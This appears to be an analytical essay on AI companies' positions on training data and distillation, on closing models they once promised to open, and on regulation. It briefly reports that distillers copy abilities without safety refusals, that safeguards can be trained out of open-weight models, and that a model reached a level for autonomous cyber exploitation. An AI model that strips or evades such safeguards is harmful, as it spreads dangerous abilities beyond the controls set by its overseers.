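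OpenAI says it pioneered ways for publishers to tell its crawlers their preferences. It introduced its main control in August 2023, about five months after releasing GPT-4, so opting out could affect only models trained after that. The company deserves some credit for the control, but it did not offer publishers this choice when it first collected their work.

The principle is therefore sound, but developers have not always followed it when doing so would have cost them money. Anthropic has at least paid for its pirated books, but it did so with a trial approaching, so the payment is weak evidence that it had accepted the principle.

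### A rival product

Developers also say that distillation produces a direct substitute for what they sell, since a model trained on Claude's answers competes with Claude for the same customers, while training a model on newspapers does not produce another newspaper. This distinction has some legal support. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a search tool on material from the legal database Westlaw. The judge rejected Ross's fair use defence largely because the company was building a competitor to Westlaw. Ross's tool was not a chatbot, and the case was on appeal in September 2026.

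Publishers reply that chatbots compete with them too. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) compares the figures on each side. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, which suggests that ChatGPT very rarely reprints an article. The publishers counted 10.8 million articles that they say the company used. Neither figure measures how many people asked ChatGPT about the news and then had no reason to visit the newspaper's site.

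The Justice Department's brief makes the substitution argument harder for developers to use. Its lawyers say that competition alone is not the kind of harm that copyright law prevents. A new article may take readers from an old one, but the old one's owner has no claim unless the wording is closely similar. If that is right, it should also apply to a distilled model that writes its own answers. The Didion example is particularly awkward for developers because she learned by copying Hemingway and then competed with him by writing fiction.

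Their argument about purpose applies less well to distillation. The department contrasts an article, written to inform or entertain readers, with a model built to do many other things. A distilled model has much the same purpose as the model it learned from, so a judge might find the copying less transformative. A developer could argue without contradiction that training on news is fair use and distillation is not, but it would have to base the distinction on purpose and be careful with the department's account of market harm.

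Anthropic would also need a copyright to enforce. US law protects only works with human authors, so it is doubtful that a chatbot's answers qualify. In *License to Distill*, the investment firm Variant considers whether Anthropic could instead claim copyright in its training data as a compilation, as an editor can own the selection of poems in an anthology. Variant thinks this would probably fail, because gathering whatever is available online involves little creative selection and the answers do not reveal what Anthropic selected. Most of the data also belongs to other people, many of whom are suing AI developers for scraping it.

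In its February post, Anthropic avoids most of these problems by complaining about fraud and violations of its terms without claiming copyright in Claude's answers. Politicians and commentators are less careful. Wildeford describes distillation as "essentially stealing American technology", and two House committees wrote in November of "stolen intelligence". Calling distillation theft implies a property right that developers would struggle to prove in court, and it invites comparison with authors, who usually do own what they wrote.

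### National security and lost safeguards

The third distinction is about China. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers can pass the capabilities they extract to China's armed forces and security services, and that distillation undermines American controls on the export of advanced chips. These concerns could justify treating DeepSeek more strictly than a start-up in Toronto. But developers' terms forbid both companies from using model outputs to train competing models, so national security explains only part of the objection.

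Developers and officials also use national security to defend copying at home. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that access to copyrighted material would help America stay ahead of China. In its brief, the Justice Department similarly warns that licensing fees would help competitors in countries "that do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law". These arguments share a consistent principle that the United States should do whatever keeps its AI companies in front. Under that principle, American AI companies may copy from authors, but Chinese companies may not copy from American AI companies. People who share the aim may see no conflict, but novelists whose books are in the training data gain nothing from the principle.

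The last and clearest difference between the two kinds of copying is safety. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. *Adversarial Distillation*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that distillers may copy a model's abilities without its safety measures. Scraping a newspaper may cost its owner money, but it does not spread a dangerous ability that the newspaper had kept under control.

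The strength of the argument depends on how much distillation adds to what Chinese developers could do anyway. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to ask this before they restrict models. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, but the number of exchanges does not establish this, because a few well-chosen examples may teach a model more than millions of routine ones.

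Models can also lose their safeguards without distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that anyone can strip the safeguards from a new open-weight model by the Chinese developer Zhipu with a few thousand dollars of computing. Releasing the weights of a powerful model carries this danger regardless of how the company trained it.

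### Whether the positions follow the money

Developers benefit from both positions, because fair use gives them cheap training material and a ban on distillation protects what they sell. Anthropic's complaints about distillation also support tighter export controls, which it already wanted. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company urged such controls in July on the ground that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation.

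Anthropic argues that China's rapid AI progress does not show that export controls on chips are failing. It says that much of the progress came from distillation, and that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so the controls are more necessary than ever. Both steps may be correct, but the argument deserves some suspicion because a company that wanted the controls would have reason to make it whatever was happening.

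Some evidence counts against the charge of inconsistency. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a normal and legitimate technique, which weakens its rhetoric. OpenAI argues that it does not need permission to train, but it has signed agreements with more than 20 publishers. It pays for these deals, though they can also provide news to display in ChatGPT.

On balance, the inconsistency is real but narrower than critics usually claim. A company can consistently defend training on public text and object to fraud. Its objection to broken terms of service is weaker if it has ignored other people's terms, and it cannot easily call learning from published work fair while calling learning from a chatbot's answers theft.

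### How commentators reacted

Lichtenberg, an editor at *Fortune*, described the reaction to Anthropic's February report as "notably skeptical" and quoted a Reddit user who wrote "How the turn tables", a joke from the sitcom *The Office*. People who post jokes about AI companies are a small and unusual group, so their mockery cannot show what the public thinks. The jokes Lichtenberg reports were also about Anthropic's right to complain. Somebody can find the complaint hypocritical and still believe the campaigns took place, in which case Anthropic has lost sympathy but not much credibility on the facts.

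Masnick agrees with the developers about training but objects that they want less freedom for others. In Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, he argues that a ruling against fair use would protect the biggest AI companies, since only they could afford the licences. Writing about open-weight models in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (July 2026), he accused Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". A critic who rejected fair use could dismiss both of the developers' positions, but Masnick asks them to apply their position on training to others as well.

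Others have taken the developers' side. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, published in a student journal at Brown University, Hansen (2026) called on Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and on the government to sanction the Chinese companies involved. She hopes these measures would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. These individual opinions do not show how common each view is.

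### Washington backs both positions

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told the court that training on copyrighted text is fair use. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu.

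Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the six companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation". They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from American models since 2024. They also disputed DeepSeek's best-known claim, that it had trained a leading model for $5.6 million. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that this figure leaves out the cost of data gained through distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say it had directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's development in AI.

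A month later, Klaassen (2026) compared the two documents in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*. Washington considers it fair use for American companies to train on the world's writing, but a "malicious attack" for Chinese companies to train on American output. Klaassen concludes that Washington "can't have it both ways". This criticism is directed at the government, not the developers. The government cannot easily attribute the inconsistency to separate departments, because the FBI is part of the Justice Department.

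The two documents do not contradict each other. The department defended training but did not address how developers had obtained their copies. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, but complained that the Chinese companies had gained unauthorised access and broken terms of use. Klaassen's charge is stronger as a complaint about unequal concern. The government did not criticise American companies' use of pirated books in its brief, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the companies the government was protecting face lawsuits over their own training data.

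Officials also seem to have relied on what the developers told them. Anthropic wrote of "industrial-scale campaigns" in February. The White House used "industrial-scale" in a memo in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the agencies put it in the title of their advisory. The agencies also described a technique that Anthropic had already reported, in which prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. CyberScoop's summary of what Moonshot sought closely follows Anthropic's list, including the phrase "coding and data analysis". Outside the executive branch, Toner (2026) cited reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April.

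The agencies may have checked these claims against their own intelligence. The advisory covers more companies than Anthropic's February post, and several developers reported similar attacks. Even so, many of the relevant records are on the developers' servers, and nothing in the advisory suggests that officials doubted the developers' accounts of them.

This is fairly good evidence that developers kept the government's support despite the inconsistency, but weaker evidence about their credibility. American officials want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, so they had reason to back both positions even if they privately thought the developers were hypocrites. They might have trusted the developers' evidence less if it had supported a conclusion they disliked.

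A judge is closer to a neutral listener. In January 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the Times case, to keep private its messages with lawyers about deleting pirated data. Stein said the messages might be protected, but "it's not a good look" for the company to have wavered in its position, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). That was one remark at a hearing, and it concerned a change of position within the case, not the contrast between scraping and distillation. It still suggests that developers take a greater risk when the same person hears both positions and has no stake in believing either.

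### The court case and the policy

OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of news organisations each asked Stein in September to rule in their favour without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported that a victory for the Times could wreck AI companies' business models, while one for OpenAI could weaken publishers' control over their work. The news organisations have since urged Stein not to find fair use. They say the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, when Rijo reviewed the case in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

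Sag calls the Justice Department's brief a "huge victory" for OpenAI and agrees with most of it, but notes that Stein is free to ignore it. He also thinks the department separates training from output too sharply. If a company trained a model only on the Harry Potter novels and the model reliably produced close imitations, those imitations would be some evidence of why the company had copied the books.

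The government has so far done less about distillation than its language might suggest. By mid-October, according to Zhou, it had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign companies, in response to the allegations. Zhipu was already on the list. On 15 November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the model theft bill. Two days later Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were using distillation more widely, which could undercut the controls on chips. On 20 November the House committees recommended penalties for "illicit extraction".

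A ruling for OpenAI could also help the companies it accuses. Variant expects a distiller facing a copyright claim to argue that its use was transformative, and the broader Stein's reasoning about training, the easier that argument would be to make. Developers would then rely even more on their terms of service, and therefore on the principle that a company must respect the conditions under which others offer their work.

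## Promising open models and then closing them

OpenAI and Meta both once argued that spreading AI widely would make it safer, and both now keep their most capable models closed. They say more powerful models require more caution, which is plausible. But closing a model also protects the company's revenue from it, so outsiders can't easily tell why either company changed its position.

### What the companies promised

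OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders promised that OpenAI would share any patents with the world, but said only that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, code and blog posts. They did not mention releasing trained models. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, from the same month, committed it to seek to open-source technology "when applicable".

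Many people heard a stronger promise. The journalist Steven Levy wrote, in a passage that P2P Foundation's *Open AI* reproduces, that OpenAI "vows to make its results public" so that superhuman computers would not lead to the dystopia some people fear. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, told Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible.

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's founding announcement the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In that copy, AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends "as possible". Either OpenAI edited it later or the institute had a different draft. If OpenAI deleted "safely", it was probably not trying to hide its earlier position, because the word would have helped it defend closing its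 models.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a fuller case for openness on 23 July 2024, when Meta released the weights of its Llama 3.1 model. Some of his reasons were commercial. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reports that he had disliked building products under Apple's rules, did not want to depend on another company's AI, and thought Llama could become the industry standard only if it stayed open "generation after generation". He added that Meta's business, unlike those of its closed rivals, did not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away did not cut its revenue.

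Zuckerberg also argued that open models would be safer than closed ones because outsiders could inspect them and find faults. He said criminals could use them too, but governments and large companies could keep the criminals in check by running the same models on far more computers. He thought keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, because its spies could steal them.

Meta's openness already had limits. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had objected in 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted how people could use it. In an April 2024 podcast interview, Zuckerberg had said that Meta would stop opening its models if their abilities changed so much that releasing them seemed irresponsible.

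### What OpenAI's founders said in private

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in 2024, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose. OpenAI responded that March by publishing some of the founders' emails. In one, sent on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, research director Ilya Sutskever told Musk that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever worried that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough computing power could build an unsafe AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science, although sharing everything was still the best strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term.

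The email shows that the safety argument for closing models existed years before OpenAI had a product to protect, so the company did not invent it to justify ChatGPT. But the email also shows that one of its leaders expected openness to end and valued it in the meantime as a way to attract staff. A researcher who joined in 2016 because of the public announcement would not have known this.

OpenAI disclosed in its April 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing. Anyone who joined or donated after that had fair warning. Experiments by Jordan and colleagues suggest that people resent hypocrites mainly for creating a false impression. If so, the 27 months between the email and the Charter should damage OpenAI's credibility more than its later decisions to close particular models.

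Musk was poorly placed to bring this complaint because he had agreed to the plan. He sought $150 billion and lost, as Tabios (2026) reported in May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict is weak evidence about OpenAI's honesty on openness, because a jury in such a case decides whether a company broke a legal duty to the plaintiff, and a company can mislead the public without doing that.

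### How the policies changed

OpenAI first held back a language model in February 2019. It announced the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but released only a version about a twelfth of that size, citing worries about fake news, impersonation and spam. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It released larger versions in May and August, while outside researchers studied how people might misuse them. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

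OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019. When it offered GPT-3 to customers in June 2020, it sold access to the model and kept the weights private. It gave three reasons, the first being that sales would pay for its research. The others were that most people could not afford to run such a large model and that OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it.

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to overtake it. Safety would have been the more flattering explanation, so his admission is some of the best evidence about OpenAI's motives.

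Sutskever also told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly. That does not fit well with his 2016 email, which described early openness as useful and later secrecy as the plan. A company is entitled to close its models for either reason, but OpenAI has used each explanation when it was convenient.

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter about "personal superintelligence" that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The same day he told investors that Meta had never opened everything. He said some models were becoming too large for most people to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. He also mentioned safety to the investors, but the letter left out the concern about competitors. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm with a similar temptation to tell its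 union one story and its bond-raters another. Meta's investor call was public, so anyone could compare it with the letter.

### What they release now

OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025. In January, days after DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but said that not everyone at the company agreed. In July he postponed the planned open-weight release for more safety tests, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. On 5 August, Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) introduced developers to OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

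OpenAI's flagship models have stayed closed. Between 22 September and 4 November 2026, it announced GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and a new image generator, and described none of them as open-weight.

Meta now follows much the same policy. *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 12 October 2026) presents the company's most capable models, which Meta offers to subscribers and, through a paid API, to programmers. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on launch day Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has since said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg).

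Meta released an open model three days after Muse Wonder. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a system with 816 billion parameters that runs on two desktop computers. The model Meta opened was version 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), although version 1.3 had already been out for six weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when version 1.3 came out, Meta would not say whether it would open that one.

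Meta deserves some credit for keeping a specific promise. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that when Meta released Glimmer, a much smaller open model, in August, Wang said the company was preparing to open version 1.2. Meta did so within about two months.

Lambert, who studies open models, reports that under the Muse Spark Open licence, a company earning more than $20 million a month from all its business needs a separate agreement with Meta to deploy the model in products. Under the older Llama licences, only companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed one. Users of Muse Spark Open must also display the words "Built with Muse". The same conditions cover the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure that they may train other models on them. Meta had changed Llama's licence in 2024 expressly to allow such training.

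Zuckerberg still makes the old argument about safety when he talks about rivals. Kitson notes that Zuckerberg recently suggested on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, so this suggestion is compatible with its policy if "secret" means that nobody outside the company can use the model. The suggestion is harder to reconcile with his 2024 argument, which depended on outsiders being able to inspect the weights and run them on their own computers.

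### How OpenAI's language changed

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined whether OpenAI's public language had changed along with its conduct. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that mention ethics, all from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, counted each concept by year, and used software to sort common phrases into themes. They also read the passages about ethics. The table gives some of their counts for the website.

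| Concept | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 13 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 2 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Benefiting humanity | 0 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title had contained the word. Ethics appeared more often in research publications, in 31 of the 180 that Wilfley and colleagues checked. They conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower language of safety and risk. They call this ethics-washing, which means that a company talks about ethics for its reputation without letting ethics constrain what it does.

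The numbers support a more modest conclusion. They are raw counts, so they would rise if OpenAI simply published more, as a company with hundreds of millions of users probably would. OpenAI also did not drop the vocabulary of ethics, since its website did not use the word "ethics" at all before 2019. If anything, its rare use of the word makes it a poor example of ethics-washing.

Mentions of safety rose sixfold in 2023, the year of the closed GPT-4 report. OpenAI may have been using safety to justify secrecy, or it may have had many more safety problems to write about after releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Word counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

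### Why outsiders cannot tell the reasons apart

When a company closes its most capable models, outsiders can infer almost nothing about whether it did so for safety or for profit. The models that are most dangerous to release openly tend to be the most capable, and these are usually the most profitable to sell. A company would therefore close them whether it cared only about safety or only about money.

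Other models are more informative. The table sets out what each motive would lead a company to do if it were the only one.

| Kind of model | If only safety mattered | If only profit mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and valuable | Close it | Close it |
| Dangerous but worth little | Close it | Open it, if that brings goodwill |
| Harmless and valuable | Open it | Close it |
| Harmless and worth little | Open it | Open it, if that brings goodwill |

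When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, it had no product and lost little income, so the decision is fairly good evidence that people there were worried about misuse. Critics called it a publicity stunt, and it did bring publicity, but a company that wanted only attention had no need to spend nine months releasing the model in stages and asking outsiders to study its effects.

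OpenAI's o3 model belongs nearer the third row. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that o3 was below the "High" danger level in every category it tracked, but still did not release the weights. OpenAI could reply that released weights cannot be recalled, so a careful company wants a margin of safety. That reply does not work for the original GPT-4, because by August 2025 OpenAI had released the weights of gpt-oss, a better model on most tests, and releasing GPT-4 as well would have added little danger. Keeping GPT-4 closed could still protect trade secrets, or keep authors from searching the weights for traces of their books.

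Meta's recent decisions are consistent with either a safety motive or a commercial one. An older model is both less dangerous and less valuable than a new one, so a company with either motive would open it first. The clearest change at Meta is in its business. In 2024 Zuckerberg explained that Meta could afford openness because it did not sell access to models, but now it does. His argument that openness is safer did not depend on how Meta made its money, but his explanation of why Meta would stay open did. A reader who took that explanation seriously could have predicted that Meta would close its best models once it began charging for them.

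By Zuckerberg's own account, Meta's earlier openness did not reduce its revenue, so it should have counted less in the company's favour than a financial sacrifice would have.

### Evidence that could separate them

A company can make its motives easier to judge by announcing, before it builds a model, which abilities would lead it to withhold the weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes close to this by defining levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each requires. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This gives OpenAI a specific reason not to publish Astra's weights, based on a standard it set before it had the result.

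The threshold would be better evidence of motive if OpenAI also opened the models that fell below it. It did something like this with gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to imitate a malicious user, and found that it still did not reach the High level. But OpenAI has never promised to open every model that passes such a test, so the framework can explain only why it keeps models that reach the High level closed.

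Meta says that Muse Spark Open met its own framework's thresholds for release. Muse Wonder's results against the same thresholds would be more revealing. Failing them would be a good reason to keep that model closed, but if it passed, Meta must have another reason. Wang's phrase "security and performance" is consistent with either.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make it safe enough to release, and Lambert estimates that this lowered its score on a widely used index of ability by about one point. If that is typical, safety training is a small obstacle to releasing more models. But the training may not be enough, because people who download a model can train the safeguards out. Meta recommends that developers add further protections around the model, which a malicious user would not do.

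The information a company withholds besides the weights can also suggest its motives for secrecy. Details of a training method might help someone build a dangerous model. Misuse is a less obvious reason to withhold a general description of where GPT-4's training data came from, and OpenAI had a strong legal reason not to provide one. A company worried only about misuse could show such information to independent auditors. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share more details with outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh secrecy against scientific value.

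### People who had relied on the promises

Researchers spent money and time trying to reproduce models that OpenAI had not released. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own version of the full GPT-2, which they had trained using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed in 2020 to build an open alternative to GPT-3, spent years on models that remained smaller than the original.

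Researchers who used OpenAI's closed models instead found that the company could withdraw them. In March 2023 it gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex and that nobody would be able to repeat those experiments. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available to researchers. These cases show what researchers lose when models are closed, but not that anyone had planned their work around OpenAI's 2015 promises.

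Developers who built on Llama were better protected, because a model they had downloaded kept working whatever Meta decided later, but they could no longer expect a better one. Lambert writes that before October 2026 the best American open models were largely irrelevant to users who needed leading performance. Excluding Muse Spark Open and a new model from the start-up Reflection, he counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one. Meta's change of policy probably contributed to this gap, but so did the disappointing performance of Llama 4 and the speed of the Chinese developers.

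There is little sign that developers now refuse to deal with Meta. Lambert criticises the new licence as an unnecessary risk, but expects many people to build on the model and many to ignore the terms. He has found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of similar size and ability. His forecast is one well-informed observer's, made two days after the release, but it makes sense because developers can test a model they have downloaded without trusting the company that made it. They need to trust Meta only if their plans depend on the next release, and Zuckerberg's "generation after generation" should now carry little weight on that subject.

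There is less evidence about officials, but the European Union, at least, did not have to rely on developers' promises. Its AI Act exempts developers of truly open-source models from some paperwork. The exemption depends on what a company releases and under what licence, and it does not cover models that pose a systemic risk. Meta therefore cannot claim it for Muse Wonder by promising to publish the weights one day.

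## Asking for regulation and then opposing it

The European Union's AI law let it set its own conditions for open models. The United States has no comparable federal law, and senators considering one have repeatedly asked AI developers for advice. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman urged them to create an agency that would license powerful models. In May 2025 he told a different Senate committee that a system of government approval would be "disastrous".

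### What Altman proposed in 2023

The first hearing took place on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records three proposals from Altman. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape. Independent experts would audit the results.

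Altman limited this proposal in ways that later accounts often leave out. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in many fields, and not for "what these models are capable of today". He told Senator Jon Ossoff that it should apply only above some threshold, such as the ability to help create new biological agents, so that small companies and open-source developers could work under lighter rules. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", and registration could mean no more than telling the government that a model exists.

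The proposal pleased the senators. When Lindsey Graham asked about an agency, Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic", and Graham told him he was on the right track. Christina Montgomery of IBM said existing regulators could do the job, and Graham replied that he could not understand how she could say that. Any witness who wanted the senators' approval that day had a reason to support an agency.

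### What Altman said in 2025

The Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025. *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), his written statement for the hearing, proposed no regulation. The chairman, Ted Cruz, asked Altman how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

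Lima-Strong (2025) introduces the exchange in *Transcript* by describing Altman as rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release. That description is too broad, because Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman did not object to companies testing their own models. He also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". The table compares his positions at the two hearings.

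| Question | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Should government approve powerful models before release? | Yes, through a licensing agency | No, a heavy-handed system would be "disastrous" |
| Who should work out the standards? | Government, with advice from many experts | Industry first, after which government can adopt them |
| Should outsiders test models? | Yes, the law should require audits | Yes, outside testers are "a critical part" of OpenAI's process |
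| Is self-regulation enough? | No | No |
| What should Congress do? | Create an agency that can withdraw licences | Pass one "light touch" federal framework |

Altman still supported some regulation, but he reversed himself on its most demanding part. A licence that a developer must hold before releasing a model is a form of prior approval. Schatz remarked after Altman's answer that he did not think anyone on the committee was proposing European-style approval, and Altman's 2023 proposal was the closest to the one he had just condemned. Altman could reply that Cruz was asking about a clumsy system covering ordinary products, while his own proposal covered only the most powerful models, but he did not draw that distinction at the hearing.

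The condition Altman had set for licensing was also closer to being met, so by his own 2023 reasoning the case for a licensing agency had become stronger. In his 2025 statement, he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI while Donald Trump was president. In February 2025 the company had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, a capability similar to one of the thresholds Altman had suggested to Ossoff.

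### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that *Time* had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. The most important was a paper that OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, since that category carried strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It also opposed an amendment that would have extended the category to systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work, saying that a separate rule on labelling AI content would be enough.

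The European Parliament left that amendment out of the version it approved in June 2023, and gave the makers of "foundation models" (powerful general-purpose systems) fewer duties. OpenAI told *Time* that it had supported creating this category. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result.

OpenAI sent its paper eight months before the Senate hearing and before it had released ChatGPT, which weakens critics' frequent claim that the company opposed regulation in Brussels while requesting it in Washington. The two positions are also compatible. GPT-3 was far less capable than the systems Altman wanted to license, and a company can reasonably want strict rules for future models and light ones for current models. Altman's remark in London later in May 2023 is harder to reconcile with his testimony. He told reporters that OpenAI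 might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave.

A better criticism is that OpenAI offered its own safeguards in place of the rules it opposed. In its paper, the company described them at length and suggested that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasts about its safety work but refuses when anyone proposes making it a legal minimum. A Commission source recalled that OpenAI's staff did not say what good regulation would look like at a meeting in June 2022. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its comments, and that both the act and the technology had changed since.

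Altman called for regulation in public, but officials heard the objections in private, and it took a freedom of information request to reveal them. Farrell and Gibbons showed why a listener should worry about a speaker who can address two audiences separately.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 OpenAI had to take a position on SB 1047, a California bill aimed at much the same models that Altman had wanted the government to license. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow written safety plans and hire outside auditors, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill did not require a licence or government approval, so in that respect it was less strict than what Altman had proposed in 2023.

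OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in a letter to state senator Scott Wiener on 21 August. The company wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with threats such as biological weapons, that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that engineers and companies might leave California. It accepted that states could legislate on narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

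Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is nearly right, because OpenAI objected to state enforcement of safety plans rather than to the plans themselves. Wiener also called the warning that companies would leave California a "tired argument", since the bill would apply to any company serving Californians, wherever it was based (Fortune, 2024).

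OpenAI opposed a state bill that would have bound it, on the principle that Washington, not the states, should regulate powerful models. This principle is coherent and fits Altman's request for a federal agency, but the federal bills OpenAI listed as having its support make the principle look less demanding. One would have given Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models with developers' consent. The others would have widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. None would have made OpenAI obtain a licence, pass a test or submit to an audit.

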